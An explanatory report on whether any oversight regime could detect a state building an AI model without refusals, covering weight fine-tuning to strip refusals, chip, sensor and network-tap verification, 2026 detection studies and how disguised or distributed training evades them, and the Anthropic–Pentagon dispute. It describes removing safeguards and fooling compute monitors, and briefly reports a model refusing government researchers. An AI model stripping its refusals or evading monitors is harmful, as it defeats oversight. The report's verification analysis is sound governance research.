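# Could any oversight regime detect a determined state building an unrestricted AI model?

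## What an unrestricted model is and what a monitor would have to notice

An unrestricted AI model carries out its controller's requests without the refusals that developers normally train into their models. Companies that sell general-purpose AI train their models to refuse some requests, such as help with a biological weapon. A government may find some refusals inconvenient when planning for war or monitoring its own population, and it may prefer to keep a model without them secret from outsiders.

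Detecting a state that is building an unrestricted model is a problem of verification, which means checking that someone else keeps to a rule. People have practiced verification in nuclear arms control for decades. For advanced AI, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) counts only a handful of research papers on the subject between 2023 and 2025. In this report, an oversight regime is any set of rules and checks meant to reveal forbidden AI work, whether a domestic law, the conditions on a chip sale or a treaty. A covert project is AI work that a state conceals from anyone entitled or trying to monitor it.

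### Weights, training and refusals

A modern AI model is a network of simple processing units. Each connection between two units has a numerical strength, called a weight. The weights are stored in computer files that people can copy like any others, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model and alter it.

Training sets a model's weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, divides the work into stages. In pre-training, the developer feeds the network vast amounts of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network makes a mistake. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and a leading system built from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but no consistent tendency to refuse requests.

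Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually far cheaper than the training that created it. The developer may give the model worked examples to imitate, or reward answers that human raters like and penalise those they dislike. Most refusals come from this stage. Developers then add filters, which are separate programs that inspect requests and answers and block some of them. The trained refusals and the filters together make up the model's safeguards.

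Anyone who holds a model's weights can remove its refusals and turn off its filters without the original developer seeing. Training put the refusals into the weights, and further training can take them out. The operator decides whether a filter runs at all. A customer who reaches the model over the internet can't directly change either safeguard, because the company keeps the weights on its own machines and can watch what the customer asks. Researchers are trying to make models that resist being retrained to drop their refusals, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this has proved hard to do robustly.

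The developer even chooses what its model should refuse. Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, publishes a "constitution" describing how Claude should behave, but it covers only the general-access models. The company has other models, built for specialised uses, that do not fully fit it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that the constitution leaves open who must approve changes to it.

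Two units come up throughout the debate. A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, and the total number of FLOP measures how much computing a training run used. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) puts the training compute of the most powerful systems of 2024 at roughly 10^25 FLOP. An H100-equivalent, or H100e, measures computing capacity. A cluster rated at 5,000 H100e can do the work of 5,000 H100s, a widely used chip from the American firm Nvidia, even if it contains other chips. In one of their cost estimates, Baker and colleagues use a peak speed of about 2 × 10^15 operations per second for an H100. At that speed, 10,000 H100s would perform 10^25 FLOP in just under six days. Real training runs fall well short of peak speed and would take several times as long.

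### Three routes, and the traces they leave

A state can train its own model from scratch without training it to refuse requests. The size of such a project would expose it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, argues for monitoring computing power because large-scale AI needs physical clusters of machines, which outsiders can measure and few firms supply. One manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. A monitor could look for the building, its cooling plant and power supply, the chip orders, the money and the staff.

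None of these traces is unique to an unrestricted model, though. A state that trains an ordinary national language model needs the same hall and chips. Developers mostly train models to refuse requests during fine-tuning, so a project that plans to skip this training looks from outside like one that hasn't reached it yet. A monitor that relies on these traces is therefore looking for an undeclared or oversized training run, and has to learn the run's purpose some other way.

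A state can avoid the expensive stage by altering weights it already holds. These may be its own, from a national laboratory or an earlier lawful project, in which case it has nothing to acquire, or they may be openly released. The UK AI Security Institute estimates that openly released models trail the best closed ones by only four to seven months in cyber capabilities, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, already hosts thousands of versions with the guardrails deliberately removed, according to the think tank CFG's *Can open-weight models ever be safe*. A ministry that downloads one of these does no training, so there is very little for anyone to notice.

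Stealing weights is different because the victim may notice the theft. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identifies no publicly confirmed theft of model weights up to December 2025. This offers little reassurance, because the report also cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers, and a completely successful theft may never become public.

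However the state got the weights, a monitor can then look only for the people who fine-tune the model, its later use, and the fine-tuning job itself, which is small compared with the original training. Some developers are experimenting with identifying marks in the weights, and researchers are working on ways to tell whether one model descends from another. These methods help only a monitor who has access to the model, and making them survive later modification is an unsolved problem.

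The last route is to have a developer supply a version without the usual limits. The traces are mostly the contract, the negotiations behind it, and the engineers who adapt the model. The United States offers a well-documented example of such negotiations. Anthropic tells buyers in *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* that these models "refuse less" when handling classified material and went through the same safety testing as its other models. Their limits are looser in this narrow respect, but they are far from unrestricted.

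In February 2026, according to CBS News' *What's behind the Anthropic-Pentagon feud*, the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow the military unrestricted use of its technology or lose all government contracts. Anthropic wanted to keep two limits, one on mass surveillance of Americans and one on targeting decisions made without human involvement. The Decoder's *Anthropic still won't give the Pentagon unrestricted access to its AI models* (2026) relays a senior official's claim to Axios that OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed to drop, for Pentagon work, the guardrails that apply to ordinary users. A contract that permits every lawful use does not by itself change a model's weights. Anthropic trains its models to avoid potentially harmful actions, so the Pentagon would probably need the company's engineers to adapt them, The Decoder notes.

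The dispute went to court, and the court released emails between Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a Pentagon undersecretary, Emil Michael. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic – Pentagon emails reveal the real fight*, reads them as showing that the two sides fought over guardrails, not access. Open Magazine's *The Claude War* recounts that a federal judge later ruled against the Pentagon and called its treatment of the company retaliation. This was not a covert project, but much of the record exists because one supplier objected and sued. In these reports, the public information about the three companies that reportedly agreed comes from an official talking to a journalist. If every party had wanted secrecy, the same contract and engineers would have been there as traces, but nobody would have been obliged to reveal them.

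### The state and its watchers

In this report, a determined state has money, chips, competent staff and a secrecy law it can use to punish disclosure. It also expects others to watch it and plans accordingly. Baker and colleagues set a similar standard, looking for methods that work even against states determined to conceal violations.

Such a state may be a democracy or an autocracy. The Pentagon dispute is one reason not to assume it is an autocracy. Amodei, who was a party to that dispute, gave another in an essay quoted by CBS News. He argued that democracies normally have safeguards against turning the army and the intelligence services on their own people, and that AI may offer a way round them because the tools need so few people to operate. His argument does not depend on his side of the dispute. An autocracy has less to fear from judges and newspapers, but it buys chips in the same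 concentrated market as everyone else, and foreign intelligence services take at least as much interest in it.

The watchers differ in what they can demand and what they can see. Domestic regulators and courts can compel documents and testimony unless the law exempts national security work, but they belong to the state they are watching. Chip suppliers and their governments know how many chips they sold and to whom. They can also check on buyers afterwards, as the US State Department already does for defence goods under its Blue Lantern programme. Wasil and colleagues suggest something similar for AI hardware. Rival states can act under a treaty, which may let them check declarations and send inspectors, or they can spy. Remote spying, by satellite or interception, for example, is called national technical means and does not need the observed state's consent.

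A detection channel is an independent way of learning about a covert project. Wasil and colleagues describe ten methods. Five (remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence) need little or no access to the suspected state, three require it to admit inspectors, and two rely on features built into the chips. How useful a channel is depends heavily on the route the state takes.

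| Route | Domestic regulators and courts | Chip suppliers and their governments | Rival states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training from the start | Budgets, permits, any required notice of large runs | Large orders, chips missing from the records | Construction, heat, power use, undeclared sites |
| Altering weights already held | Complaints from staff, and little else | Probably nothing, if the state already owns enough chips | Theft from one of their own companies, human sources |
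| A version from a developer | Contracts, lawsuits, press reports | Little, since the developer's chips serve many customers | Human sources or interception at the developer or the ministry |

Research on verification mostly concerns the top row. Baker and colleagues consider only work that uses thousands of high-end chips for several months, partly because checking smaller uses would mean intruding on ordinary computing. They concede that this is a limitation, since a frontier model might be dangerous even if nobody runs it at scale. Even if outsiders can verify rules on large training runs, they may not be able to detect a ministry fine-tuning a model it already has.

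### Suspicion, evidence and time

People who argue about whether a state "would be detected" often mean different things by it. They may mean that someone would become suspicious enough to look harder, or that someone would find evidence strong enough to justify serious action. That evidence would have to persuade someone with the power to act, such as a judge who can order a halt, a supplier who can stop shipments, or treaty partners who can impose sanctions. How strong it must be depends on the audience and the consequences of being wrong.

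Timely detection must come early enough for others to respond before the state benefits from the project. Wasil and colleagues ask for warning that is "early" and "reliable", with "early" meaning before the violator has gained any meaningful advantage. They trace the idea to a 1946 American report on the control of atomic energy.

Moving from suspicion to evidence takes time. For ambiguous findings, Baker and colleagues propose starting with a request for clarification, then moving to a focused investigation, more intrusive checks, and finally a demand that the suspect switch off some of its clusters. They also include partial penalties. Several of these steps work only if the suspect cooperates. Refusal can count against a state, as it does in nuclear non-proliferation, but only if the state has accepted a duty to cooperate.

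Suppose a state installs 3,000 H100e in a new hall on an army base. In March a rival's satellite spots the cooling plant, and sales records show that a matching number of chips is unaccounted for. When the rival asks what the hall is for, the state replies that it runs weather forecasts and logistics, which armies do need. Baker and colleagues describe a "large leap" from locating a data centre to determining its use, and the rival cannot make that leap because it has no right to send inspectors and nobody inside has talked. By June the state's engineers have fine-tuned a model that it already held, and the ministry is using it. The regime led the rival to suspect the right building in March, but it never produced evidence that would justify sanctions. A defector who arrived with documents in the autumn would supply that evidence after the deadline had passed.

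One view is that a determined state building an unrestricted model would probably be caught. Another is that it would almost never be caught, and a third is that imperfect detection can still deter it from trying. These views differ on how likely at least one watcher is to obtain evidence strong enough to act on before the state benefits from the project, and on how likely that must be to change the state's decision.

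## The case that a state would probably be caught

A state that hides an AI project has to evade every detection method, because its rivals need only one to work. Researchers who design verification for AI treaties build on this asymmetry. They claim that governments could set up enough separate checks to make cheating not worth the risk, and that a few of these checks need no new technology. They do not claim that the arrangements in place today would catch a determined state.

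Baker and colleagues make the fullest version of the argument. They write that states "could eventually verify compliance by using six largely independent verification approaches". They list the ways to cheat, then look for several checks that cover each one.

### Four ways to cheat

The scheme starts with declarations. Organisations that own or use large clusters of AI chips report what they own and what they ran on it, and a monitor checks that the reports are true and complete. Suppose a treaty requires every large model to refuse to help with biological weapons, and a state wants one that doesn't refuse. It can cheat in four ways, and Baker and colleagues set the monitor a subgoal for each:

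- The state can give a false account of how it made a model. The monitor has to verify model histories, meaning that the declared code and data really did produce the declared model.
- The state can declare the real model and hope nobody notices the missing refusals. The monitor has to run evaluations, which are tests of what the model does.
- The state can leave a training run in a known data centre out of its report. The monitor has to account for all the large-scale computing done there.
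- The state can use a data centre it never declared. The monitor has to establish that no large hidden clusters exist.

Only the evaluations would show directly that a model lacks refusals. Under the duty to declare, leaving a large training run out of the report is itself a violation, so the monitor does not have to work out what the run is for.

The reports would contain some of companies' and governments' most valuable secrets, so Baker and colleagues want the monitor to test models and data through equipment that releases very little information, such as a pass or a fail.

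### Six layers of checks

In this scheme, a layer is a group of similar methods that could cover all four subgoals without relying on other layers. Two complete layers would therefore cover each subgoal twice.

| Layer | What it observes | What it could reveal | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-chip security features | The code and data a chip runs | False model histories, unreported work | Chips that can withstand a state's attacks, and a way to recognise disguised code and data |
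| Network taps | Data passing between chips or servers | Traffic that does not fit the declared work | Suitable taps, software to analyse the traffic, and small computer clusters that both sides trust |
| Analog sensors | Power use, heat, electromagnetic signals | More computing than the declared work needs | Sensors, tamper-proof server cases, and good models of what a given job should draw |
| Whistleblower programmes | What staff know and choose to report | Any of the four kinds of cheating | No new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work |
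| Interviews | What staff say when inspectors ask | Contradictions and slips | The same |
| National intelligence | Communications, computers, human sources | Any of the four kinds of cheating | The same, and some states are much better at it than others |

The on-chip layer relies on secure boot, which stops a chip from running unapproved system software. The approved software could keep a record of each job and sign it with a secret key stored in the chip. A signed record might confirm that a certain model came from certain code and data. The software would also have to stop the owner from deleting incriminating records. Chips could also be designed to slow down unless they periodically receive a fresh licence, which would soon make a hidden data centre useless.

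This layer would give the monitor the clearest view, but its security record is poor. Baker and colleagues mention a graduate student who used a laptop in 2020 to break an Intel security module with a high security certification. Some flaws are built into the hardware and no update can fix them, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

The off-chip layers avoid some of this trouble by putting the checks in separate devices, which engineers can add to existing chips and design for security alone. A network tap copies a sample of the data moving around a cluster, and analysts compare it with what the declared work should produce. Capturing all the data passing between chips, however, would require manufacturers to redesign some of the proprietary hardware that connects them.

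Sensor readings let a monitor check whether a state's declared training accounts for all the computing its chips did. The monitor first re-runs random pieces of that training on computers it trusts, to check that the work is genuine. It then calculates how much computing the declared training needed and compares this with what the sensors recorded. A thousand chips running for 30 days provide 720,000 chip-hours. If the declared jobs account for 700,000 of them, the state can have used at most 20,000 for something else. The method always leaves a margin of error, and keeping it small could require making and installing millions of sensors, one for every chip.

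The other three layers depend on people, and a large AI project involves many of them. Developers publicly named 287 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini, according to a count by Baker and colleagues. These lists probably omit many others who might notice something, such as construction and maintenance crews. Defeating the technical layers also takes people, who must find a flaw in a chip or tamper with it, so the personnel layers help protect the devices too. How much the personnel layers add depends on whether insiders would speak, and a state can keep the work within a small group that it vets and watches. Automation may also reduce the number of people a project needs.

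### What the 2026 tests found

Parts of the technical layers were tested before 2026. Baker and colleagues describe a pilot in which the UK AI Security Institute used security features in existing chips to run confidential safety tests with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined. Most of the 2026 work is on the sensors, and on whether someone who cannot see a chip's code can tell that the chip is training a model.

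Under laboratory conditions, software can usually detect whether a single chip is training a model. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the electric current drawn by an Nvidia H200, a successor to the H100. Their software distinguished training from other work with 97% accuracy, even for families of models that it had not been trained on. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as temperature and memory use, and reached 98% accuracy across nine types of chip. Both teams also tested their detectors on disguised training. The detectors held up against most disguises but did much worse against some that they had not been trained on, catching as little as 43% in the worst case. Gargiulo and Kulp raised their detection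 rate back to at least 98% by adding a second test.

A detector that has to learn each disguise in advance will always be vulnerable to a new one. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead recorded only the permitted work on an H200 and had software flag anything that looked different. The software caught all 188 of the hidden bursts of training that he scored, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

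The result suits a treaty based on declarations, because the monitor only has to detect that the chip did something its operator had not declared. But Kimpson used one small model on one chip, and his disguises did not adapt to the detector. The method can also fail without warning if the operator corrupts the recording of permitted work, so inspectors would have to supervise that recording and keep testing the monitor afterwards.

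False alarms could also be a problem at scale. If the rate from this test held for 10,000 chips, inspectors would face more than 1,100 alarms an hour. The test produced only one false alarm, which is far too few to estimate a rate from, but a real system would clearly need to combine readings before anyone went to investigate.

A separate difficulty is measuring how much computing took place. Using measurements from Nvidia A100 chips, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated the largest amount of hidden work that a perfect power meter could fail to rule out. In the worst case it was 116% of the machine's declared capacity, so a power meter alone proves very little. The figure can exceed 100% because chips do some kinds of arithmetic faster than others. With the tightest extra conditions, including the right to re-run the declared work, it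 fell to 5.9%. Baker et al.'s six-layer scheme already pairs sensors with re-running, and this result suggests that the pairing is essential. If the 5.9% figure carried over to a data centre with 10,000 chips, the operator could still hide the equivalent of about 590 chips working full time.

The same three researchers also studied the power use of a whole data centre in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026). Their method could pick out training hidden among ordinary use of a model, but they tested it only on simulated data.

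Work on network taps is at an earlier stage. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, specify a device that would sit on the cables connecting a data centre to the outside world. It would compute a short fingerprint of all the data going in or out and send only the fingerprints to the monitor. The monitor could later pick some at random and demand the data behind them. If an operator falsified one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record.

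The device is meant to make it impractical to get the results of undeclared work out of the data centre, though it would not stop anyone from running that work inside. It needs guards to ensure that nothing leaves by another route. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration model to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. They have published a design but no results from a working device.

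### Planning for a state that spends billions

Several of the main proposals assume that the cheating state is determined rather than careless. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) examine how the United States and China could check on each other. They assume that a cheating state may spend billions of dollars on the AI project and perhaps billions more on defeating the checks, and that its experts have physical access to the chips. They want verification to make a violation enormously harder, for example by making a forbidden training run take more than 100 times as long. A three-month run would then take more than 25 years, which would give the other detection channels plenty of time to detect it.

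Scher and Thiergart mainly recommend tracking chips instead of searching for hidden data centres. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. At declared sites they could count chips, check random samples and install cameras. All of this is possible with existing technology if states let the inspectors in, which is why Scher and Thiergart think verification is "likely feasible, even if it is needed very soon". They don't expect searches for hidden data centres to help much, except perhaps for sites with more than 50,000 chips. Their plan is weakest on chips already in circulation. There were millions by 2024, and Scher and Thiergart knew of no central record of where they were.

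In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues, a group led from Oxford, take on an even harder problem. They assume that states can train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, and that better algorithms may sharply cut the computing required. They also assume that armies and intelligence services will use AI for secret work, and that treaties may have to cover that work without exposing it. The last two assumptions are especially relevant here because a government that wants an unrestricted model will often want it for its army or intelligence services.

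Harack and colleagues still conclude that verifying rules on AI in data centres appears "possible within a few years if serious efforts are made toward that goal". One version of their plan needs simple monitoring hardware in every relevant data centre and a special facility, checked by both sides, where they can run tests without revealing secrets. In their summary chart, they rate such rules as not verifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort. For AI in weapons, the rating improves only from "very limited" to "limited". Inspectors might therefore be able to detect an unrestricted model that stays in a data centre, but probably not a copy running inside a drone.

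### Training spread over many sites

Distributed training, in which separate data centres work together on one model, is an obvious way around any rule that applies only to big sites. The toughest response is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI: *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025). *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares its limits with those in other proposals. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, far less than the leading models of 2024 used, and further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP. Monitoring would begin at 10^22 FLOP or at any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. States would gather their chips in monitored facilities. If inspectors could not tell what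 some chips were doing, the state would have to switch them off and let inspectors confirm that they stayed off.

With limits this low, a state can put only 16 H100s at each site if it wants to stay below the threshold. At the peak speed used earlier, 2 × 10^15 operations per second, 16 chips would take almost a year to perform 10^24 operations. Ten such sites, with 160 chips in total, could finish in about five weeks, or in a few months at realistic speeds, if they could exchange data quickly enough. Distributed training therefore remains possible under a low threshold, and a regime could lose track of so few chips. But any unmonitored cluster of more than 16 H100s would break the rules, whatever it was used for, and an ambitious project would have to hide a great many sites.

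The other checks would have to catch projects that the threshold misses. Baker and colleagues point out that whistleblowers and records of who holds each chip can expose a project even if it never fills a large building. Scher and Thiergart favour limiting how quickly data can move in and out of each group of chips. A model needs little bandwidth to send written answers to its users, but sites training a model together need far more. A group of 128 chips could have fast internal connections and a slow external one, which would let it serve customers but not usefully join a distributed training run. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could do this with small changes to existing equipment. The limit would restrain only the chips that inspectors know about.

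Koopmanschap and Barten are fairly confident that chips under supervision can be controlled. If sensors and inspectors cannot settle a doubt about a facility, the authorities can cut all its power, which works however clever the operator is. They also think tracking can keep new chips under control, since few companies make the essential parts and governments could halt production in an emergency. They are much less confident about finding chips that a state has already hidden.

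### The inspection scheme in Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put many of these ideas into a detailed scenario called *AI 2040 Plan A*. It describes how the United States and China might delay superintelligence until 2040, and the group presents it as a recommendation rather than a prediction.

Each country would regulate its own companies, and the other would check. The two governments would first trace the existing chips, most of which sit in enormous data centres that are hard to hide. They would trace the rest through the customer records of firms such as Nvidia and TSMC. They would then move the chips to licensed data centres, or "whitesites", which the other side's auditors could visit and where special equipment would monitor the work. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, a sympathetic blog post, says that this equipment would take one or two years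 to get ready. The blogger has recommended grants to organisations developing it, so he knows the field but is not neutral.

The cost looks manageable. According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of the plan, the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and each new data centre would cost between 0.1% and 1% more. They add that although a few chips would escape the count, a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with visible projects.

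This is a good answer if the danger is a secret race to superintelligence. It is less helpful if a ministry just wants a model that will obey any order, because a covert project can fall well behind the leaders and still produce one.

Critics also question whether the scheme is as close to ready as its supporters suggest. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, reports that many essential systems do not exist yet, according to the plan's own assessment of verification. He adds that the two sides would still have to trust each other's initial declarations, the monitoring hardware, the inspectors, and the people who settle disputes. His objection shows that Plan A would need continuing political agreement as well as good sensors, but it does not show that inspections would fail to find violations.

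### How small chances add up

Supporters of this view do not need any one channel to be reliable. If the channels are independent, so that a failure in one makes a failure in another no more likely, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is

P = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

where each p is the chance that one channel detects the project. Suppose that chip records have a 30% chance of exposing it, satellites 20% and insiders 25%. The chance that all three miss it is 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.42, so the chance that at least one finds it is 58%. Six independent channels would reach 90% with only about 32% each. All the percentages in these examples are illustrations, not estimates of how well real channels perform.

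The chance of detection also grows with time. A monitor with a 10% chance of finding the project each year has a 41% chance over five years, because 1 − 0.9^5 = 0.41. A state that runs a large secret programme for a decade therefore takes a considerable risk, even if its rivals are rather bad at finding it. But at the same yearly rate, the chance of detection within six months is only about 5%, and the state may have its model by then.

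The formula applies only to channels that could detect the same project. Baker and colleagues warn that a regime is roughly as strong as its weakest subgoal, because a sensible cheat will choose the route where detection is least likely. Suppose inspectors would catch 90% of undeclared runs in known data centres but only 58% of projects at hidden sites. A state that understands this will build a hidden site, and adding sensors to the known data centres would not raise its 58% chance of being caught.

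The argument for six layers is strongest if every layer covers the hidden sites. The personnel layers can cover them in principle, but the devices can do so only if every chip is tracked from the factory or built to stop working without a licence. The calculation also assumes that the layers fail for separate reasons, which sceptics of detection dispute.

### What the case depends on

Baker and colleagues make their main claim only for large projects, though they think two of their layers, on-chip features and network taps, might also work for smaller ones. A developer could encrypt a model's weights so that only monitored chips could decrypt them. The monitor would then know about every use, and nobody could secretly take a copy elsewhere and remove its refusals.

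This is the only part of the scheme that directly addresses a state altering weights it already has, and it would need to be in place before the state got an unprotected copy. It would not work for models that companies have already released openly. Baker and colleagues do not expect the other layers to be robust for small projects, because so few people would be involved and the computing could fall within the sensors' margin of error.

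Most of the scheme also requires the state's consent. The state must allow the taps, sensors, inspections and interviews, and a whistleblower programme works much better if inspectors can meet staff regularly. Intelligence agencies can operate without permission. Baker and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies rather than its own inspections. Harack and colleagues think states cannot reliably learn the details of each other's computing from outside, and therefore favour cooperation. Scher and Thiergart assume that the major powers want an agreement as urgently as the United States wanted action after the attacks of 11 September 2001. No such agreement binds a state today, so if a government starts work on an unrestricted model now, the main ways to detect it are foreign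 intelligence, reports from its own staff and whatever its chip suppliers can see.

The technology is also unfinished. Baker and colleagues expect the on-chip and off-chip layers to remain "circumventable until there is substantial progress" on the problems they list, and Scher and Thiergart say the vast majority of their methods need years of research. The 2026 studies add to this research, but they mostly involve single chips, simulations and designs, while the treaties would have to cover millions of chips.

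The delay matters because detection gets harder every year, as better chips and algorithms let a smaller and cheaper cluster do the same work. Baker and colleagues accept that no regime is likely to hold back a particular capability forever. They want to use verification to monitor the most advanced systems, so that governments have time to prepare defences before everyone else can build similar systems.

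## The case that a state would almost never be caught

Sceptics doubt that a state would let others build a complete verification scheme around its secret work, or that the scheme's checks would fail independently of one another. They can still accept that a complete scheme would expose a large hidden project. Most writers have made only part of this case. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain why governments refuse the inspections that arms control needs, and critics of Plan A such as Friedman raise similar doubts about AI. The rest of the case relies on legal and arithmetical arguments.

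### Who may inspect classified AI work

The European Union's AI Act is one of the broadest AI laws in the world, but Article 2(3) excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion depends on the purpose, so it covers private contractors as well as ministries. Because the use must be exclusive, a system built for the army comes under the Act if the police later use it for law enforcement, according to the Act's preamble. A government that wants an obedient model to monitor its own population therefore has a reason to label the work national security, and a regulator who never hears of the system can't dispute the label.

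Some US states have passed their own laws on the most capable models. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. Developers may redact what they publish to protect national security, but they must explain the redactions as far as they can and keep the full text for five years. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also applies to developers. Neither law gives state officials access to federal agencies, and the US Constitution generally bars states from regulating the federal government's own operations.

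National and international promises on AI also provide little means of catching a state. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) describes it as voluntary and legally unenforceable. Days earlier, the United States had announced an AI incident channel and a continuing dialogue with China, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The channel carries only what each government chooses to report and does not let either country check the other's data centres. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI excludes national defence.

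No foreign government, international body or private auditor now has a general right to inspect a state's classified AI work. In many democracies, legislators on intelligence committees, internal inspectors and judges can demand their own state's secret papers, but they are usually not allowed to tell outsiders what they find.

Verification researchers know this and want a treaty to change it. Baker and colleagues cite the Cuban Missile Crisis as evidence that a severe enough threat can make rivals cooperate quickly. That possibility is a reason to prepare the technology now, but it doesn't give anyone access before a treaty exists.

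### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The best-documented recent attempt by a government to loosen the limits on its AI took place largely in public. Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California recounted it in her ruling of 27 August 2026 in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense). American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, since March 2025. The government vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it for top-secret work, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon already prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, and the Pentagon did not treat those terms as a security risk at the time.

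In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run weapons by itself, and that existing surveillance law was written before AI changed what was possible. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a strategy requiring an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services. *When the Court Said Orwellian*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the strategy as calling for models "free from usage policy constraints".

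Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers that might compromise military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make the company provide Claude without the restrictions. Lin later observed that the first threat implied Anthropic was a danger, while the second implied it was essential to national security.

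Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military suppliers from doing any business with it. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning Michael, the undersecretary negotiating with Amodei, wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to him about the latest draft contract.

The Pentagon had relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged them in two courts. Lin ruled for Anthropic on the first law. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising the administration, and that the record contained no reasonable basis for expecting sabotage. On 25 September 2026, a D.C. Circuit appeals court panel upheld the designation under the second law by two votes to one, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

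Both rulings can stand because the laws differ. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the first law concerns an "adversary", while the second covers "any person". The appeal judges did not accuse Anthropic of bad faith. According to myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, they said the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The dissenting judge would have required malicious intent under the second law too.

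The Pentagon can therefore keep excluding Claude from its contracts, while Lin's order blocks the wider measures. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

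### A limit in a contract and a refusal in a model

The Pentagon and Anthropic were negotiating over a usage policy that Lin called "a purely contractual limit" and that Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing. If the Pentagon had got Anthropic to delete the policy, an inspector who tested Claude Gov the day before and the day after would have seen the same answers.

Trained refusals, by contrast, remain in the model wherever it is used. Anthropic trains Claude not to help make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons, and to respect values such as privacy and political freedom. The appeal judges relied heavily on this training. Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes their concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies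 Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers at a government agency. Lin gave much less weight to refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked promptly with the government to fix the problem.

An outsider might therefore learn from an "all lawful uses" clause what a ministry wants, but would need access to the model to find out whether the ministry got it.

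Sceptics can argue from the dispute that a state may not need a covert project. The Pentagon wrote its demand into official policy, and Hegseth told Anthropic that many other vendors had never raised such concerns. A regime designed to find hidden work would have had nothing to find. A government also might not see this as wrongdoing. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a supplier who reserves control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty in operations. He filed a brief on the Pentagon's side, but the concern is reasonable. An official who shares it could order a model with fewer refusals through normal procurement and classify only the details.

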